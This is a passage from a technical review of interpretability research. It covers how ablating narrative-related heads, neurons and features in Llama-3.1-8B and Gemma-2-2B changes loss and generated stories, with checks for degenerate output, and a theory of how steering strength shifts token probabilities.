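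A component's activity on existing text doesn't establish what it does when the model writes. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) reports that ablating neurons which distinguish literary prose from AI-generated text often improved the model's own prose. This result doesn't test whether the probability drop predicts changes in generated text, but it is a reason to measure those changes separately.

To measure the effect on loss, Liu and colleagues ablated each set while the model processed 394 other human-rated passages with teacher forcing, and tested whether loss rose more on passages with higher narrativity. To measure the effect on generated text, they used 900 prompts on 90 topics, half asking for a story and half for an explanation, and had two other language models rate the generated texts. The table gives the correlation between added loss and narrativity, and the change in the generated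 texts' narrativity, averaged here over the three traits.

| Ablated set | Loss correlation | Change in rating | Change with random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 28 heads | 0.27 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4,157 neurons | 0.65 | −0.53 | −0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1,211 features | 0.84 | −1.25 | −0.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 3 heads | 0.13 | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 3,470 neurons | 0.65 | −0.63 | −0.09 |
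| Gemma-2-2B, 2,529 features | 0.86 | −1.51 | −0.39 |

Ablating the features had the largest effect on both measures in both models, followed by the neurons and then the heads. The number of components doesn't explain this order, because there were more neurons than features. Each selected set was compared with the average of ten random sets of the same size. Ablating random heads had almost as much effect as ablating the selected ones.

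The agreement is encouraging, but it rests on six sets from two models. The loss correlation also differs from a probability drop, because it measures how selectively the loss rises on narrative text, not how much it rises. A set could have a correlation of 0.9 while barely raising the loss. The table supports the claim that an ablation that hurts the prediction of stories in particular tends to make generated text less like a story.

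The average over all prompts understates the effect on stories. Before ablation, Llama's texts scored an average of 4.05 for characters when the prompt asked for a story and 1.78 when it asked for an explanation. The average for explanations could fall by at most 0.78 points, because the scale starts at 1. When Liu and colleagues ablated only the 416 features most closely tied to characters, the score fell by 2.38 on story prompts and 0.61 on explanation prompts.

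The trait scores were also less specific than their names suggest. On story prompts, ablating those 416 features lowered the rating for the sequence of events by 2.02 points, while ablating the features tied to events lowered it by 1.59. This may reflect how the model works, or a text without characters may give a judge little to rate as events.

### Checking for broken output

Feature ablation did break some of the texts. Liu and colleagues called a text degenerate if it had at most two words or a repetition rate of at least 0.6, where

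repetition rate = 1 − (number of different four-word sequences) / (number of all four-word sequences)

A text without repeated sequences scores 0, and one that loops for a long time approaches 1. One text that Llama generated under ablation repeated "Metamorphosis is a process of change from one form to another" until it reached the length limit.

| Degenerate texts | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
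| No ablation | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| Random features ablated | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| Narrative features ablated | 12.7% | 14.1% |

Since a looping text tends to get low scores on all three traits, these failures could explain some of the fall in narrativity. To check this, Liu and colleagues removed every prompt for which either the intact or the ablated model had produced a degenerate text. This left 770 of the 900 prompts for Gemma and 713 for Llama. None of the effects changed by more than 0.11 points, and all remained larger than the effects of any of the ten random sets. Stricter and looser limits on repetition, from 0.4 to 0.8, gave the same result.

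Broken text therefore doesn't explain most of the effect. The check can't rule out subtler damage, such as dull sentences that don't repeat four words in a row. It also keeps only the prompts whose output stayed readable after the ablation, and these may be unusual in other ways. The decoding method also hid some of the damage. Liu and colleagues used contrastive search, which considers the four most likely tokens at each step and penalises those that resemble the text so far. They chose it to reduce repetition, so greedy decoding would probably have produced more loops.

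The two models that judged the generated texts agreed closely with people on the 394 human-rated passages, with rank correlations of about 0.89. But those passages came from ordinary genres, not from ablated models, so they don't show whether the judges were equally reliable on text that an ablation had damaged. This matters because a judge's error cancels in the comparison only if it is the same for all texts, such as rating each one half a point too low.

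Liu and colleagues also tested the ablated models on questions with fixed answers, where the models write nothing. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, ablating the narrative features raised accuracy by 2.5 points more than ablating random features in Llama and by 2.8 points more in Gemma. They warn that this doesn't mean the ablated models would write fewer falsehoods. The test only compares the probabilities of prepared answers, and a model that gives the true answer the highest probability of those listed may still write something else.

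### When the next token is easier to predict than the text

Steering is similar to ablation, but it adds a signal to the model instead of removing one. Researchers have a theory of how steering affects next-token probabilities and have also examined the text that steered models generate. To steer a model towards a concept such as joy, they average the model's internal vectors over texts that express the concept and subtract the average over texts that do not. They then add the resulting vector, multiplied by a strength α, to the residual stream.

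Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what this does in a simplified model that has learned its training probabilities exactly. Let p(z) be the probability of token z before steering, and M(z) its average log-probability after texts with the concept minus its average after texts without it. Steering adds α × M(z) to the token's logit, apart from a constant shared by all tokens, so

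steered probability of z = p(z) × exp(α × M(z)) / (sum of the same expression over all tokens)

As α increases, a token gains probability while its M(z) is above the current average of M, weighted by the steered probabilities, and loses probability once its M(z) is below that average. The average keeps rising, so most tokens first become more likely and then less likely, and only those with the highest M keep gaining. The theory also predicts that the total probability of the concept's tokens follows an S-shaped curve.

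Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven language models. The rise and fall in the probability of single tokens appeared across models and concepts. For generated text, they sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every strength, and a language model judged whether each one contained the concept. The share of texts with the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, but for some concepts and layers, the most likely token over a range of strengths was a punctuation mark, and the text degenerated.

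They also point out that sampling can hide a change in probability. Suppose a concept's tokens have a combined probability of 0.00001 at each position of a 100-token text, and steering raises it tenfold. In a sample of 384 texts, the expected number that contain such a token rises from 0.4 to 3.8, which a researcher could easily miss. The two measures agree more closely once the concept's tokens are likely enough to appear regularly.

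For feature directions, steering is fairly similar to ablation. Liu and colleagues ablate a feature by subtracting its direction times its current activation, which amounts to steering away from it. But the feature's activation limits the size of that step, while a researcher can make the steering strength α as large as they like. Ablating one feature is therefore less likely to push the model into the extreme range where steered text breaks down. The hidden changes at low probabilities don't depend on extreme strengths and should affect ablations as well.

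### Why single components are hard to compare

Liu and colleagues ablated components in sets partly because testing them individually would have taken too much computing. Generating up to 128 tokens for each of 900 prompts takes up to 115,200 token predictions per ablation, or nearly 140 million if each of Llama's 1,211 features is ablated separately. Measuring the model's loss on the 394 human-rated passages for each of those ablations would take only about 477,000 passes through the model, because teacher forcing scores a whole passage in one pass.

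Even with enough computing power, the trait scores would be too noisy to show the effect of ablating most individual features. Ablating all 1,211 features lowered the rating for characters by 1.53 points, with a 95% margin of error of 0.10. If each feature contributed equally and the effects added up, one feature would account for about 0.0013 points. Reducing the margin of error to 0.001 would take roughly 10,000 times as many prompts. A few features probably matter much more than the average and might have detectable effects. For the rest, researchers would need a more sensitive criterion, such as whether the text stays identical, even though that criterion counts a paraphrase as a change.
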